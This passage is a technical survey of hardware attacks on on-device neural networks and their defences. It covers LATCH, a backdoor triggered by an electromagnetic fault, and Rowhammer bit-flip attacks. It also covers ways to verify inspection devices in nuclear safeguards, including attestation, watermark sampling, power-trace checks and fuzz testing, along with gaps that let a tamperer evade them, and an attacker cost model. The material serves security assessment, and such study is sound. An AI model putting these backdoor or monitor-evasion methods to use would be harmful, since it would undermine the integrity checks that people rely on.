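| ResNet-34 | 6 | 72.6% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 7 | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.2% | 49.1% |
| VGG-11 | 32 | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.1% | 54.1% |

According to the paper's abstract, the 8-bit VGG-11 keeps an accuracy of around 70%, but this is true only when the pulse hits the middle of the network. Most of VGG-11's weights are in one layer of about 98 megabytes. One pulse corrupts roughly 15% of the bytes in a 4-megabyte piece, or 0.6% of that layer, and the remaining weights make up for the loss. The first piece, by contrast, holds the early layers, which every later layer depends on.

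A small network has no such reserve. The test chip could hold 16 copies of the warehouse camera's 250-kilobyte detector, so a single pulse could damage every layer at once. ResNet-18, the smallest 8-bit network in the test, never kept more than 6.4% accuracy.

The advantage of integers may also depend on the chip. The pulse overwrote many bytes with the hexadecimal values FE and FF. Breier and colleagues say that this sets an integer weight to its maximum, but in the signed 8-bit format they describe, FE and FF stand for −2 and −1. Many of the damaged weights were therefore close to zero, and such values usually do less harm than extreme ones. A different pattern of faults on another chip could do more damage to an 8-bit network.

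### LATCH: a fault as the trigger of a backdoor

A pulse that ruins the whole network defeats the camera, and the guard may notice that something is wrong. LATCH, the attack in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, uses one small fault to produce an answer that the attacker has chosen in advance. It has three stages:

1. On a board identical to the target, the attackers search for a fault that always changes the same byte in the same way. They move the coil over the chip and vary the strength and timing of the pulse. One fault they found sets a single byte in a layer's output to 127, the highest possible value.
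2. They plant a backdoor that responds to this byte, before the manufacturer deploys the model. They can do this during training or by editing the finished weights, which needs no training data. The edit links the byte to the chosen class through a chain of large weights.
3. Once the device is in use, they cause the fault during an inference. The byte becomes 127, and the network gives the attackers' answer.

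The same fault does not affect a network without the backdoor, because one wrong byte among thousands rarely matters.

The team reports two success rates that are easy to confuse. They first tested the backdoors on their own, and these worked in 99.2% to 100% of cases on handwritten digits and 95.3% to 100% on CIFAR-10. These figures assume that the trigger value is already present. The team then tried to produce that value with real faults on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller:

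| Where the fault strikes | Pulses that cause the fault | Voltage glitches that cause it | Backdoor success after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying of the input picture, digits | 34.3% | 32.2% | 100% |
| First layer, digits | 20.2% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Second layer, digits | 17.8% | 100% | 100% |
| One multiplication instruction in the second layer, digits | 13.0% | Not tested | 100% |
| Second layer, CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 100% | 100% |

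The chance that one attempt works is the product of the two rates. For a pulse aimed at the multiplication instruction, that chance is 13% × 100% = 13%. The first success with this target came after a median of six attempts.

An attacker can keep trying to fool a face-recognition lock until one attempt works. Repeated attempts are much less useful to a burglar hiding from a camera, because each fault affects a single inference and the camera keeps taking pictures. If each attempt works 13% of the time, the chance of hiding in ten pictures in a row is 0.13¹⁰, or about one in 700 million. Voltage glitches that work 99.9% of the time would hide the burglar in all ten pictures 99% of the time, but they require wires on the camera's circuit board, and a burglar with that much access could cut the alarm wire instead.

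LATCH also requires attackers to have access to the model somewhere in the supply chain, an identical board to practise on and, later, enough time beside the device with their equipment. They must also know when to disturb the chip. The researchers made the program signal when the targeted operation started and ended, which a finished product would not do. They think an attacker could work out the timing from side-channel measurements instead, but did not test this. The voltage glitches were also easier to time than the pulses because they were tested on a slower chip, which ran at 7.37 MHz instead of 32 MHz.

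In return, the backdoor is hard to find, because most scanners search for a trigger in the input and this one never appears there. The team tried four scanners. When the trigger was a pixel in the picture, all four found the backdoor in the digit network and three found it in the CIFAR-10 network. When the trigger was in the second layer, only one scanner found the backdoor in the digit network and none found it in the CIFAR-10 network.

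### Random flips and chosen flips

An attacker who knows the weights can use gradients to calculate which bits matter most. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) simulated this attack on 8-bit networks and cut the accuracy of four of them to chance with 6 to 19 bit flips. Flipping 64 random bits hardly changed the median accuracy of most networks.

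But even an 8-bit network contains some larger numbers. After multiplying its inputs by its weights, a layer adds a constant called a bias, which the device usually stores as a 32-bit integer. Suppose the inputs have a step size of 0.05 and the weights 0.01. The bias then has a step size of 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Flipping the top bit of a weight changes it by 128 × 0.01 = 1.28, while flipping bit 20 of the bias changes it by 2²⁰ × 0.0005, or about 524, which pushes that part of the layer's output to its limit for every picture.

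Biases make up a tiny part of the network, so random flips seldom hit them. In ResNet-18, one random flip among the biases lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while one among the 8-bit weights had no effect. Abumandour and colleagues used this difference to build an attack called CoarseHammer. It flips any bits it can in the biases, so the attacker needs to know the network's architecture but not its weights. In simulation, it cut the accuracy of six small networks to chance in at least 89.8% of runs, with at most 32 flips.

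### From simulated flips to real memory

Real memory has only a limited number of weak cells that can flip, so the attacker has to get the operating system to place the right part of the model on one. Simulations usually leave this out and assume that the attacker can flip any bit. Suppose one bit in 100 million can flip, and the attacker has searched a gigabyte of memory, or 262,144 pages. The chance of finding a page where one particular bit can flip is about 262,144 / 100,000,000, or 0.26%. For an attack that needs 28 particular bits, the chance is practically zero. CoarseHammer can use any bit in the biases, so an attacker using it would find at least one usable page at least about 95% of the time.

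Abumandour and colleagues also ran CoarseHammer on a real server, whose memory was much weaker, with about 37 flippable bits per million. One of their targets was a person detector with 211,000 parameters, about the size of the warehouse camera's. Its accuracy fell from 85.4% to a median of 50.2%, about what a detector would score by always giving the same answer. The attacker does not choose which answer that is, so the camera might miss every burglar or sound the alarm all night.

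Planting a backdoor with Rowhammer requires more precision, and unwanted flips can interfere. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ROBBIN* that hammering one row flips every weak cell within reach, and that even memory chips of the same type have weak cells in different places, so a backdoor designed for one chip may fail on another. They mapped each chip's weak cells, then designed the backdoor around all the flips that would occur. On three DDR4 chips, a common type of DRAM, the backdoor worked close to 90% of the time, and the networks kept more than 83% accuracy on ordinary pictures.

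Such backdoors need more flips on real hardware than simulations suggest. Roy and colleagues cite a simulated attack that needed 12 flips for a small network, ResNet-20. *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) used 70 on real hardware for an 8-bit version of the same network. The network's accuracy on normal inputs fell from 90.5% to 82.8%, which a manufacturer could notice by testing the running device.

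BridgeHammer targets chips whose main processor and graphics processor share memory, as they do in many edge computers. A program on the main processor alters the weights that the graphics processor then uses. The paper tests only a desktop Intel chip and leaves Nvidia's Jetson boards to future work. The attacking program also has to pause the victim's program twice, which Linux normally allows only if it runs as the same user or as an administrator.

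### What defences cost and cover

| Defence | Cost | Coverage | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a multiplication with random numbers | Ten instructions instead of one | A single fault during the calculation | *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* |
| RADAR, a two-bit checksum for each group of weights | About 1% more computation and 5.6 kilobytes for ResNet-18 | Changes to stored weights, with a 96.1% detection rate | Breier and colleagues |
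| Hashing all the weights before inference | 2.42 milliseconds for 262 kilobytes, 206 for 24.3 megabytes | Any change made before the check | Wang and colleagues |
| Error-correcting memory | 6.25% of memory on Nvidia workstation cards | One flipped bit in every 16 bytes | Lin and colleagues |
| Citadel, which separates the memory of different programs | 7.2% more memory | Rowhammer from another program | Abumandour and colleagues |

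Only the first of these would stop LATCH, which leaves the stored weights intact. The LATCH team's version uses the fact that

a × b + c = ((a + r) × b + c) − r × b

for any number r. The processor calculates the right-hand side twice, with a different random r each time, and compares the results. With a = 5, b = 3 and c = 2, choosing r = 4 gives 29 − 12 = 17, and r = 9 gives 44 − 27 = 17. If a fault disturbs one of the two calculations, the results will normally differ.

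Multiplications take up most of the running time, so protecting all of them this way could make inference about ten times slower. The camera would then need about four seconds per picture instead of 405 milliseconds. On the real chip, the team tested a simpler version that protects only the copying of bytes. The check detected a fault in 21.4% of 500 pulses and missed none. Two faults within 400 nanoseconds of each other could get past it, but the team's pulse generator needed 800 nanoseconds to recover between pulses. They note that another commercial generator can fire pulses 10 nanoseconds apart.

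Some checks add much less overhead. A program can count how many classes softmax has added up, which would expose the clock glitch that stopped the sum after the first. It can also check that the probabilities add up to 1, but this would miss the same glitch, because the glitched output, 1 for the first class and 0 for the rest, still adds up to 1.

Checksums and hashes are suited to detecting attacks on a model's stored parameters, provided they cover all of them. According to Abumandour and colleagues, most defences against bit flips protect only the weights, not the biases that CoarseHammer attacks. The hashing times come from a desktop processor and would be longer on a microcontroller. Wang and colleagues run their check only when the model loads, so it would not detect a bit that flips later.

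*GPUHammer* (2025) used Rowhammer to cut the accuracy of models on Nvidia graphics cards by up to 80%, and Nvidia recommends error-correcting memory as a defence. This memory corrects one flipped bit in a block and detects two, but it can miss three. With the correction switched off, Lin and colleagues found 387 double flips and two triple flips on four types of workstation card. With it switched on, one card still suffered an uncorrectable error about once an hour and stopped working until somebody reset it. An edge device with less memory under attack might have fewer such errors, but the team did not test one. *SANAI* (2026) proposes hiding the correction data inside the weights, so the device needs no extra memory.

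Limiting the values inside the network helps most with floating-point numbers, because a limit of 10 would reduce an output of 10³⁸ to 10. An 8-bit network already limits the output of every layer. When Abumandour and colleagues added such limits to six 8-bit networks, CoarseHammer succeeded just as often. Stricter limits for each channel lowered its success rate on ResNet-50 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but the rate stayed at 96.8% or higher on the other five.

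A glitch detector is a circuit that reacts to the disturbance itself, whatever the attacker's target. Breier and colleagues list two designs but don't give their cost or detection rates, so an assessor would have to test the specific chip. The manufacturer has to choose a chip with a detector from the start, because a software update cannot add one. If the camera only restarts after each glitch, a burglar can keep it restarting all night, so it should sound the alarm before restarting.

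## Checking a device that the adversary has held

An adversary who owns the warehouse can keep its camera for months, rather than the few minutes a burglar may get. Inspectors face this problem in nuclear safeguards, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and in arms control, where countries that have agreed to limit their weapons inspect one another. In both cases, inspectors may have to rely on equipment that the country they are checking, called the host, has held.

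Suppose an inspector installs a camera in a store of steel cylinders containing uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. A neural network on the camera counts the cylinders, and the host wants to remove one without changing the count. On-device networks for inspectors are still experimental. *Machine learning at the edge to improve in-field safeguards inspections* describes INSPECTA, an assistant that helps with tasks such as examining seals. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, has demonstrated it at laboratory scale. The evidence on checking such devices therefore comes mostly from other equipment, including radiation detectors and microcontroller boards.

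### Two sides that distrust the same hardware

Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, argue that the host has the means, motive and opportunity to tamper with the equipment: it may have the resources of a state, it could gain a secret stock of nuclear material, and it has the equipment while the inspector is away. They assume that it can get past most seals, locks and passwords without detection.

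The host also has a legitimate reason to take the device apart, because a camera near nuclear weapons could contain a hidden transmitter or create a safety hazard. New START, a treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, gave the host that right. Inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it, or copies of it, 30 days ahead. The host could partly dismantle the equipment during an eight-hour examination with the inspector present. Between uses, the host kept the equipment in its own facility.

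Specialists call the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication. Brotz explains in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* that both sides want the device to do what they agreed and nothing else. The host worries that an extra function could reveal secrets, and the inspector worries that one could hide cheating. In a treaty between two countries, each country is usually both host and inspector.

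A safeguard that reassures the host can worry the inspector, and vice versa. When the host examines the camera, its engineers have an opportunity to tamper with it. If the inspector encrypts the camera's messages, the host can't tell whether they contain secrets. Digitally signing the messages without encrypting them suits both sides, because the host can read every message but can't forge one.

Brotz classifies equipment by the last party to have sole control of it, regardless of who made or paid for it. An inspector's own camera therefore counts as the host's equipment after the host has had sole control of it for even one night.

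The two sides can also divide the work, as in the warhead-measuring system that Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024) propose in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*. The host supplies the hardware that handles secret data, and the inspector supplies its firmware. *2022 Data Authentication Demonstration*, by Brotz, Connolly and colleagues, describes how partners from Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States took inspection equipment through a host's certification in June 2022 at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons site. They wanted to learn how this process affects the inspector's trust in the data.

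Vavrek and colleagues suggest making several copies of a device, so that the parties can choose one at random and take others apart. Suppose the inspector delivers ten cameras, later picks one at random to install, and takes another home to dismantle. If the host has altered five, the chance that the inspector installs an altered camera and dismantles an unaltered one is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%. Altering any other number gives the host worse odds. But the host can still alter the installed camera after the inspector has left.

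### Attestation step by step

Attestation lets the inspector ask an installed camera what software it is running. The RFC Editor's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* sets out the general scheme, and Tschofenig, Frost and colleagues, in *Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA) Attestation Token*, describe a version for devices that follow Arm's security specifications. It works as follows:

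1. When the camera starts, each program in the start-up chain calculates a hash of the next one before running it and stores the hash where later software can't change it. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
2. The inspector sends the camera a new random number of 32, 48 or 64 bytes.
3. A protected part of the processor puts the hashes and the random number into a report and signs it with a private key that belongs to this one camera.
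4. The inspector checks the signature and the random number, then compares the hashes with reference values, which usually come from the manufacturer.

Secure boot makes the camera refuse unsigned software, whereas attestation lets somebody outside the camera find out which software it started. The random number prevents replay. Without it, the host could record a genuine report, change the model and then play back the old report at every later inspection.

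The report also shows whether debugging is switched on. Tschofenig and colleagues say that a recipient can trust the report only if the device is in its secured state or in a debug state that leaves the attestation code protected.

### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report proves that something with the camera's private key answered the challenge. If neither the key nor the start-up program has been compromised, it also proves that the camera started with the expected software. The design determines whether the report also covers the neural network. Arm's format covers the code and settings that the trusted start-up software loads, so a model file that an application opens later may not appear in the report.

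Like secure boot, this check misses changes made after start-up, because a fresh report can contain old measurements. If the host alters the weights in working memory after start-up, the camera signs the inspector's new random number together with the old hashes, and everything matches. Tschofenig and colleagues' specification does not cover measurements taken after start-up. The inspector can demand a restart before the challenge, but this also clears the altered memory, and the host can alter it again the next day. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes a similar gap on larger machines, where the main processor checks a model before moving it to the graphics processor.

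The report contains no evidence about the scene, so the camera would pass even if the host had hung a photograph of a full store in front of the lens.

Attestation also fails if the host extracts the key. A state has the resources for side-channel measurements, fault injection and opening the chip, which would be excessive for a burglary. With the key, it could sign any report on an ordinary computer. The inspector must also trust the manufacturer that vouches for the chip, which may be difficult if the manufacturer is in the host's country.

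Even a perfect match shows only that the camera has the agreed software. Brotz calls this check an exact comparison, in which one different bit means failure. Before making it, the parties need a functional comparison to establish that the agreed version does what it should and has no hidden functions. Brotz expects functional comparisons to leave some doubt and notes that many of the tools for them do not exist yet. For a neural network, the functional comparison has to rule out a backdoor, which the available scanners do unreliably.

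### Sampling a model while it runs

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) repeats the check during operation. It protects language models that a manufacturer installs on its devices. The manufacturer slightly adjusts the weights so that each layer carries a watermark, a secret string of about 20 bits. To read the watermark, a protected area of the processor gives the layer secret inputs and multiplies the output by a secret matrix.

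After every 100 tokens (pieces of text) that the model generates, the protected area picks a few of the model's layers at random, copies them into itself and reads their watermarks. If even one bit is wrong, the model is stopped and the device is reset.

The team tested six models with 1 to 15 billion parameters, each in 4-bit and 8-bit form. All the watermarked versions passed and all the unwatermarked versions failed. The checks made the models 8% to 9% slower on average and raised energy use by about 7%. Running the whole model inside the protected area would have made it roughly six to seven times as slow.

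They also simulated tampering by retraining an 8-bit Llama 3 model. When they changed all 32 layers, every layer failed. When they changed four, those four failed and the other 28 passed, so detection depended on which layers the system sampled. It samples four at a time, and the chance that it misses all the altered ones is

28/32 × 27/31 × 26/30 × 25/29 ≈ 57%

The attacker's chance of escaping detection falls to about 0.4% after ten checks, or 1,000 tokens. An attacker who changed only one layer would escape a single check 87.5% of the time and all ten 26% of the time.

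Small edits might escape detection. Even after the team had retrained every layer, about 85% of the watermark bits were still correct, leaving roughly three wrong bits per layer. An edit of a few bytes, like the one in Apple's model, might not change any of these bits, though the team did not test this.

The larger problem for an inspector is that Zhang and colleagues consider a reseller who swaps the model, and they assume that the protected hardware and the operating system are intact. A host with months and a laboratory could attack both. Zhang and colleagues argue that their design resists attacks on the protected area, but they report no experiments on this. The protected area also had 512 megabytes of memory, far more than a microcontroller has.

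### Comparing power traces

An inspector who doesn't trust the chip's own report can measure the chip's power use from outside. These measurements can reveal that somebody has changed the model, though attackers can also use them to steal it. *Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) detects changes this way without needing to know the weights.

While the device is still in a trusted place, defenders give it the same test input 500 times and record its power draw each time. They filter out most of the noise, choose one recording as the template and calculate how closely the other 499 resemble it. To check the device later, they record its power draw on the same input at least five more times and calculate how closely the new recordings resemble the template.

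The Mann–Whitney U-test then ranks the old and new values together. If the model is unchanged, the new values should be scattered among the old ones. If all five new values are lower than all 499 old ones, something has probably changed, because random ordering would produce this only about once in 266 billion tries.

Paul and Zuzak tested four small networks, including a person detector, on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller. The table combines the results for all four.

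| Model on the device | Correct with 3 recordings | Correct with 5 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained to contain a backdoor | 282 of 400 | 400 of 400 |
| Last layer retrained on wrong labels | 219 of 400 | 400 of 400 |
| Four parameters changed, as if by bit flips | 67 of 400 | 400 of 400 |
| Original | 195 of 400 | 400 of 400 |

The paper's totals of 2,400 detected changes and 800 correctly cleared originals combine the tests that used five recordings with those that used ten. In another test, on a network for handwritten digits, the method detected all 100 single-bit changes.

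The results with three recordings are a reason for caution. The researchers set the alarm to sound only if a result had a probability below 0.00001, so an original model should cause a false alarm about once in 100,000 checks. It caused 205 false alarms in 400 checks. They explain that the test needs at least five recordings to be valid, but a small sample normally makes a test miss changes rather than raise false alarms. The power draw may have drifted between the early and late recordings. If so, the perfect score with five recordings is surprising and needs repeating on other devices.

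A check with five inferences would take only about two seconds on a camera that needs 405 milliseconds per picture, plus the time to analyse the recordings. However, every device needs its own template, and a new one after every model update. Paul and Zuzak also made the program signal the start and end of each layer, although they suggest ways to do without these signals.

The method can't distinguish tampering from a failing component or a change in the surroundings. A camera that has spent a year in a hot storeroom might fail the test even if nobody has tampered with it, and a treaty would have to specify what happens then. The inspector must also bring the measuring equipment, since a host that controlled it could play back old recordings. The host has reason to object, because power measurements can reveal what the device has been processing.

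A host that had obtained the test picture could keep the original model on the device, run it whenever that picture appears and run an altered model the rest of the time. Paul and Zuzak recommend monitoring only the last layer to save effort, and that layer would look normal during the test.

### Replaying unusual inputs

Fuzz testing means giving a system random and often abnormal inputs to see how it reacts. Vavrek and colleagues propose a version in which the inspector runs a secret random sequence of inputs on the device before handing it over and records the responses. When the device comes back, the inspector runs the same sequence and compares the new responses with the recorded ones. This tests the sensor, firmware, libraries and settings together.

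The researchers used a gamma-ray detector connected to a small computer. Each sequence consisted of 100 30-second measurements of the same weak caesium-137 source, for a total of 50 minutes. Between measurements, they randomly changed settings such as the amplification and, in one test, the computer's clock.

Radioactive decay is random, so even an untouched detector never gives the same counts twice. The team therefore calculated

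D = average over all channels of (p − p′)² / (p + p′)

Here p is the earlier count in one of 1,024 energy channels and p′ is the later one. If they differ only by chance, D is close to 1. For example, counts of 100 and 110 contribute 100/210 ≈ 0.5, which chance could easily explain. Counts of 1,000 and 1,100 contribute 10,000/2,100 ≈ 4.8, so the same 10% difference is harder to explain by chance when the counts are larger.

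The researchers then acted as a cheating host that removes 10% of the nuclear material from a weapon. They put malicious code into a public software library that the measuring program uses. The code duplicated 10% of the detected gamma rays, but only between 2 and 3 pm on the day of the inspection. The program file stayed the same, so a hash of that file alone would still have matched.

The random clock settings ranged from 1 to 4 pm, and about a third of them triggered the code. D exceeded the alarm threshold of 2 in 38 of 100 measurements, compared with none on the untouched device. A narrower trigger would be harder to find. If the code were active for only one minute of those three hours, a test with 100 random settings would have about a 57% chance of missing it.

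In a second attack, the code compared the total count with the expected one, then added or removed gamma rays to close the gap. Changing the amplification changed the count and triggered the code, which raised D above the threshold in 70 of 100 measurements. The team had to raise the threshold to 4 for this test, probably because the detector had drifted. One measurement on the untouched device still exceeded it, possibly because the detector had just started up. Under the team's rule, any measurement above the threshold sounds the alarm, so an honest host would have failed the check.

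These sequences took place within a few hours in one room. Under a treaty, weeks and a long journey might separate them, which would make drift worse. Vavrek and colleagues also point out that malicious code could activate only when the device measures weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, and not caesium, so the inspector might need to test with weapons-grade material. They recommend fuzz testing as one of several measures that together make cheating too difficult or expensive.

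They did not try the method on a neural network, but it could suit the cylinder camera. The inspector could feed it a secret sequence of strange pictures and compare the scores. Integer arithmetic normally gives exactly the same score for the same pixels, so any difference would be suspicious and the inspector would mostly not need to set a threshold. The test would still miss a backdoor that responds only to a particular mark on a cylinder, unless one of the pictures contained that mark.

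### Uranium cylinders that a network misreads

The host can also alter the picture without changing the camera's software. Farley and Katinas demonstrated this in *Deep Deception*, a 2023 Sandia report, using pictures of uranium hexafluoride cylinders from the Limbo dataset. Gastelum, Shead and Marshall describe the dataset, which contains both real and computer-generated images, in *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards*.

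Farley and Katinas used the gradient-based Carlini–Wagner attack to make a highly accurate model misclassify every picture they attacked, with changes that people could not see. The attack also worked on pictures with more than one target object.

The 100% rate applies to a subset of the dataset and to an attacker who controls the digital image. Farley, Gastelum and Shead (2022), in an earlier presentation with the same title, state that they left the trained model unchanged and altered the original pictures of cooling towers. Neither demonstration shows that a host could get the same effect by painting a pattern on a cylinder.

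A host with custody of the device may well be able to control the digital image by putting a small circuit between the camera's sensor and its processor. It may also get the gradients legitimately if its right to examine the software includes the model. Plachinda and Reyes (2022) warn in *Exploiting Internet of Things (IoT) Data Streams* that a state could similarly intercept and alter the data it sends to the IAEA so that the agency's models miss a diversion of material. Grimes, Otto and Wilson (2022) report in *Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Safeguards-Relevant Activities and Spoofing* that inspectors make little use of plant operators' own instruments, partly because tampering is hard to rule out.

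Most checks on the software and model would miss such a circuit because it changes neither. The table compares this attack with one that changes the weights in working memory.

| Check | Detects a picture altered on its way from the sensor | Detects weights altered after start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation at start-up | No | No |
| AttestLLM | No | Yes, if the change breaks the watermark of a sampled layer |
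| Michscan | No, if the test input is already in the device | Yes, if the altered model runs during the test |
| Fuzz testing | Only if the test pictures pass through the circuit while it is active | Only if the change is still there and affects the test pictures |
| Signing in the sensor | Yes, unless the host has the key | No |

*CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes a Sandia sensor that signs and numbers its messages. The sensor's enclosure destroys the private key if it detects tampering. A host that inserted a circuit behind the sensor to alter a picture could not sign the altered version, and a host that opened the enclosure should find no key.

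Farley and Katinas also showed how to detect altered pictures with a Fourier transform, which separates an image into coarse and fine patterns. The check examines the picture itself, so it could work even if the host had stolen the signing key. But a host that knew about it could try to calculate a change that passes, as other researchers did with the drone-tracking checks.

None of these measures helps if the host empties a cylinder and puts it back. The camera takes a genuine picture, the network counts correctly, and every report is valid. The inspector needs evidence from outside the camera, such as the cylinder's weight. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists short-notice visits and random sampling among the usual ways to counter deception. If one of 100 cylinders is empty and the inspector weighs ten at random, each visit has a 10% chance of finding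 it.

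## How an attacker compares costs and gains

A state that holds a device for months has the time and resources to try almost any of the attacks described so far, but a burglar has to choose. They could cover the warehouse camera's lens tonight, or spend weeks preparing a printed pattern that hides them from the detector.

### A formula for the gain per use

For an attacker who wants to make money, the comparison comes down to

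gain per use = pV − m − qL − F/n

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and V is what a success is worth. m is the cost of each attempt, such as transport and a newly printed shirt. q is the chance of getting caught, and L is the resulting loss. F is what the attacker spends once on preparation, and n is the number of times they use the result. p and q are separate because a burglar can get away with the goods and still be arrested a week later.

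Knowledge of the hardware, firmware, model and training data changes these numbers. If the burglar knows the hardware, they can rehearse on their own camera. This lowers F, and also q, because failures at home alert nobody. Knowing the firmware raises p because it reveals the decision threshold. It also reveals whether the camera reports a blocked lens, which affects q for the cruder attack.

Having the model lowers F and raises p, because the burglar can calculate a pattern instead of guessing one. Having the training data lowers F by making a surrogate easier to build. If the data reveal a weakness that the burglar can exploit without computing a pattern, F falls almost to zero.

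### Covering the lens or preparing a pattern

All the numbers in this example are invented. A successful burglary is worth $2,000, and getting caught costs $2,000.

| | Covering the lens | Prepared pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation (F) | $0 | $10,000 |
| Cost of each use (m) | $5 | $50 |
| Chance of success (p) | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Chance of getting caught (q) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Gain per use before preparation | $395 | $1,150 |

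For the lens, the gain per use is 0.6 × 2,000 − 5 − 0.4 × 2,000 = $395. For the pattern, it is 0.7 × 2,000 − 50 − 0.1 × 2,000 = $1,150, or $755 more. The burglar recovers the pattern's initial cost of $10,000 on the ninth use, but needs 14 uses to earn more than by covering lenses, since 10,000 / 755 ≈ 13.2.

If the burglar finds a readable model file and preparation costs only $2,000, the pattern wins from the third use.

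Most of the pattern's advantage comes from stealth. The lower chance of getting caught is worth $600 per use, and the higher chance of success is worth $200. A manufacturer can make the crude attack unprofitable by programming the camera to sound an alarm when its picture goes dark. If this raised q for the covered lens from 0.4 to 0.6, a burglar who covered the lens would lose $5 per attempt, but one who could afford the pattern would be unaffected.

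### When knowledge is worth buying

The most the burglar should pay for the model file is the difference between what they could earn with it and the most they could earn without it.

| Planned uses | Best total without the file | Pattern made with the file | Most the file is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $790 (lens) | $300 | $0 |
| 3 | $1,185 (lens) | $1,450 | $265 |
| 5 | $1,975 (lens) | $3,750 | $1,775 |
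| 10 | $3,950 (lens) | $9,500 | $5,550 |
| 14 | $6,100 (pattern) | $14,100 | $8,000 |
| 50 | $47,500 (pattern) | $55,500 | $8,000 |

The file is worthless for one or two burglaries, because covering the lens is still better. Its value stops rising from the 14th use, because the burglar would then prepare a pattern even without the file, so having it only saves them $8,000 of work.

Usually nobody offers the file for sale, so the burglar has to open a camera without knowing whether the file is readable. Nayan and colleagues could extract roughly one in three distinct models from Android apps without meeting any protection. If the chance that the camera's file is readable is also one in three, a burglar who plans ten uses should spend up to $5,550 / 3 = $1,850 on finding out. A cheap camera and a flash reader cost much less than that.

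The value of the target matters too. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) models attackers who spend more on an adversarial example when they expect to gain more from it. If each warehouse held $20,000 of goods instead of $2,000, the $10,000 pattern would be the better choice from the fourth use onward.

### Identical devices, updates and varied models

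Identical devices make preparation more worthwhile because they increase n. If one pattern works on 1,000 cameras and the attacker uses it once on each, the preparation costs $10 per use. At that scale, hiding the model file does little good because it adds only $8 per use. The person who prepares the pattern could also sell it to many burglars, none of whom could justify the preparation alone.

Updates reduce n, the number of times the burglar can use a pattern. If the manufacturer replaces the model every month and the burglar breaks into two warehouses a month, each pattern can be used only twice, and covering the lens is the better attack even if the burglar can read the model file. This assumes that the old pattern fails on the new model. Patterns often transfer between similar models, so the manufacturer should test known patterns against each update before release.

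Shipping different models on different cameras has a similar effect. Suppose the burglar plans 20 burglaries and the cameras carry five different models, so each pattern gets four uses. Without readable files, the burglar would lose $5,400 on each pattern, whereas covering lenses four times would gain them $1,580. With readable files, they would gain $2,600 on each pattern, so the variety would no longer deter them. The manufacturer would need ten models to cut the uses per pattern to two, and would have to test all ten.

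### Official ratings of attack effort

Security evaluators rate effort in points instead of money. A widely used method comes from Common Criteria's *CEM:2022*, the manual for certifying products under an international security standard. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, offers a version of this method as one of three ways to judge how feasible an attack is. Pickford and colleagues list the points for the road-vehicle version in *Systematic Risk Characterisation of Hardware Threats to Automotive Systems*. The two versions differ only in how they score time.

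| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time, Common Criteria | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two, three, four, five and six months; longer 19 |
| Time, ISO/SAE 21434 | Up to a week 0, a month 1, six months 4, three years 10, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
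| Access | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

The evaluator adds up the points. Under Common Criteria, an attacker with "Basic" potential could succeed if the total is 9 or less. The higher bands are Enhanced-Basic (10–13), Moderate (14–19), High (20–24) and Beyond High (25 or more). ISO/SAE 21434 names its bands by feasibility, so they run the other way. An attack that takes little effort has high feasibility (0–13 points), and the remaining bands are medium (14–19), low (20–24) and very low (25 or more).

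Two attacks from earlier sections have scores at opposite ends of the range. One is copying SafetyCore's model from a phone and using it to calculate altered pictures. The other is LATCH, in which an electromagnetic pulse triggers a backdoor planted in the supply chain. The scores are approximate, and the times are guesses.

| Factor | SafetyCore | LATCH |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two weeks: 2 (ISO/SAE: 1) | Two months: 7 (ISO/SAE: 4) |
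| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Experts in neural networks and in fault injection: 8 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Sensitive: 7 |
| Access | Unlimited, on the attacker's own phone: 0 | Easy, with a practice board and a short visit: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| Common Criteria | 8, Basic | 27, Beyond High |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | 7, high feasibility | 24, low feasibility |

LATCH scores one point short of the very low feasibility band. An evaluator would give it 27 points, which falls in that band, if they rated access as moderate because someone also needs access to the model before deployment. Common Criteria says its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting to the technology. It also says that one factor can replace another, as when an attacker buys better equipment to save time.

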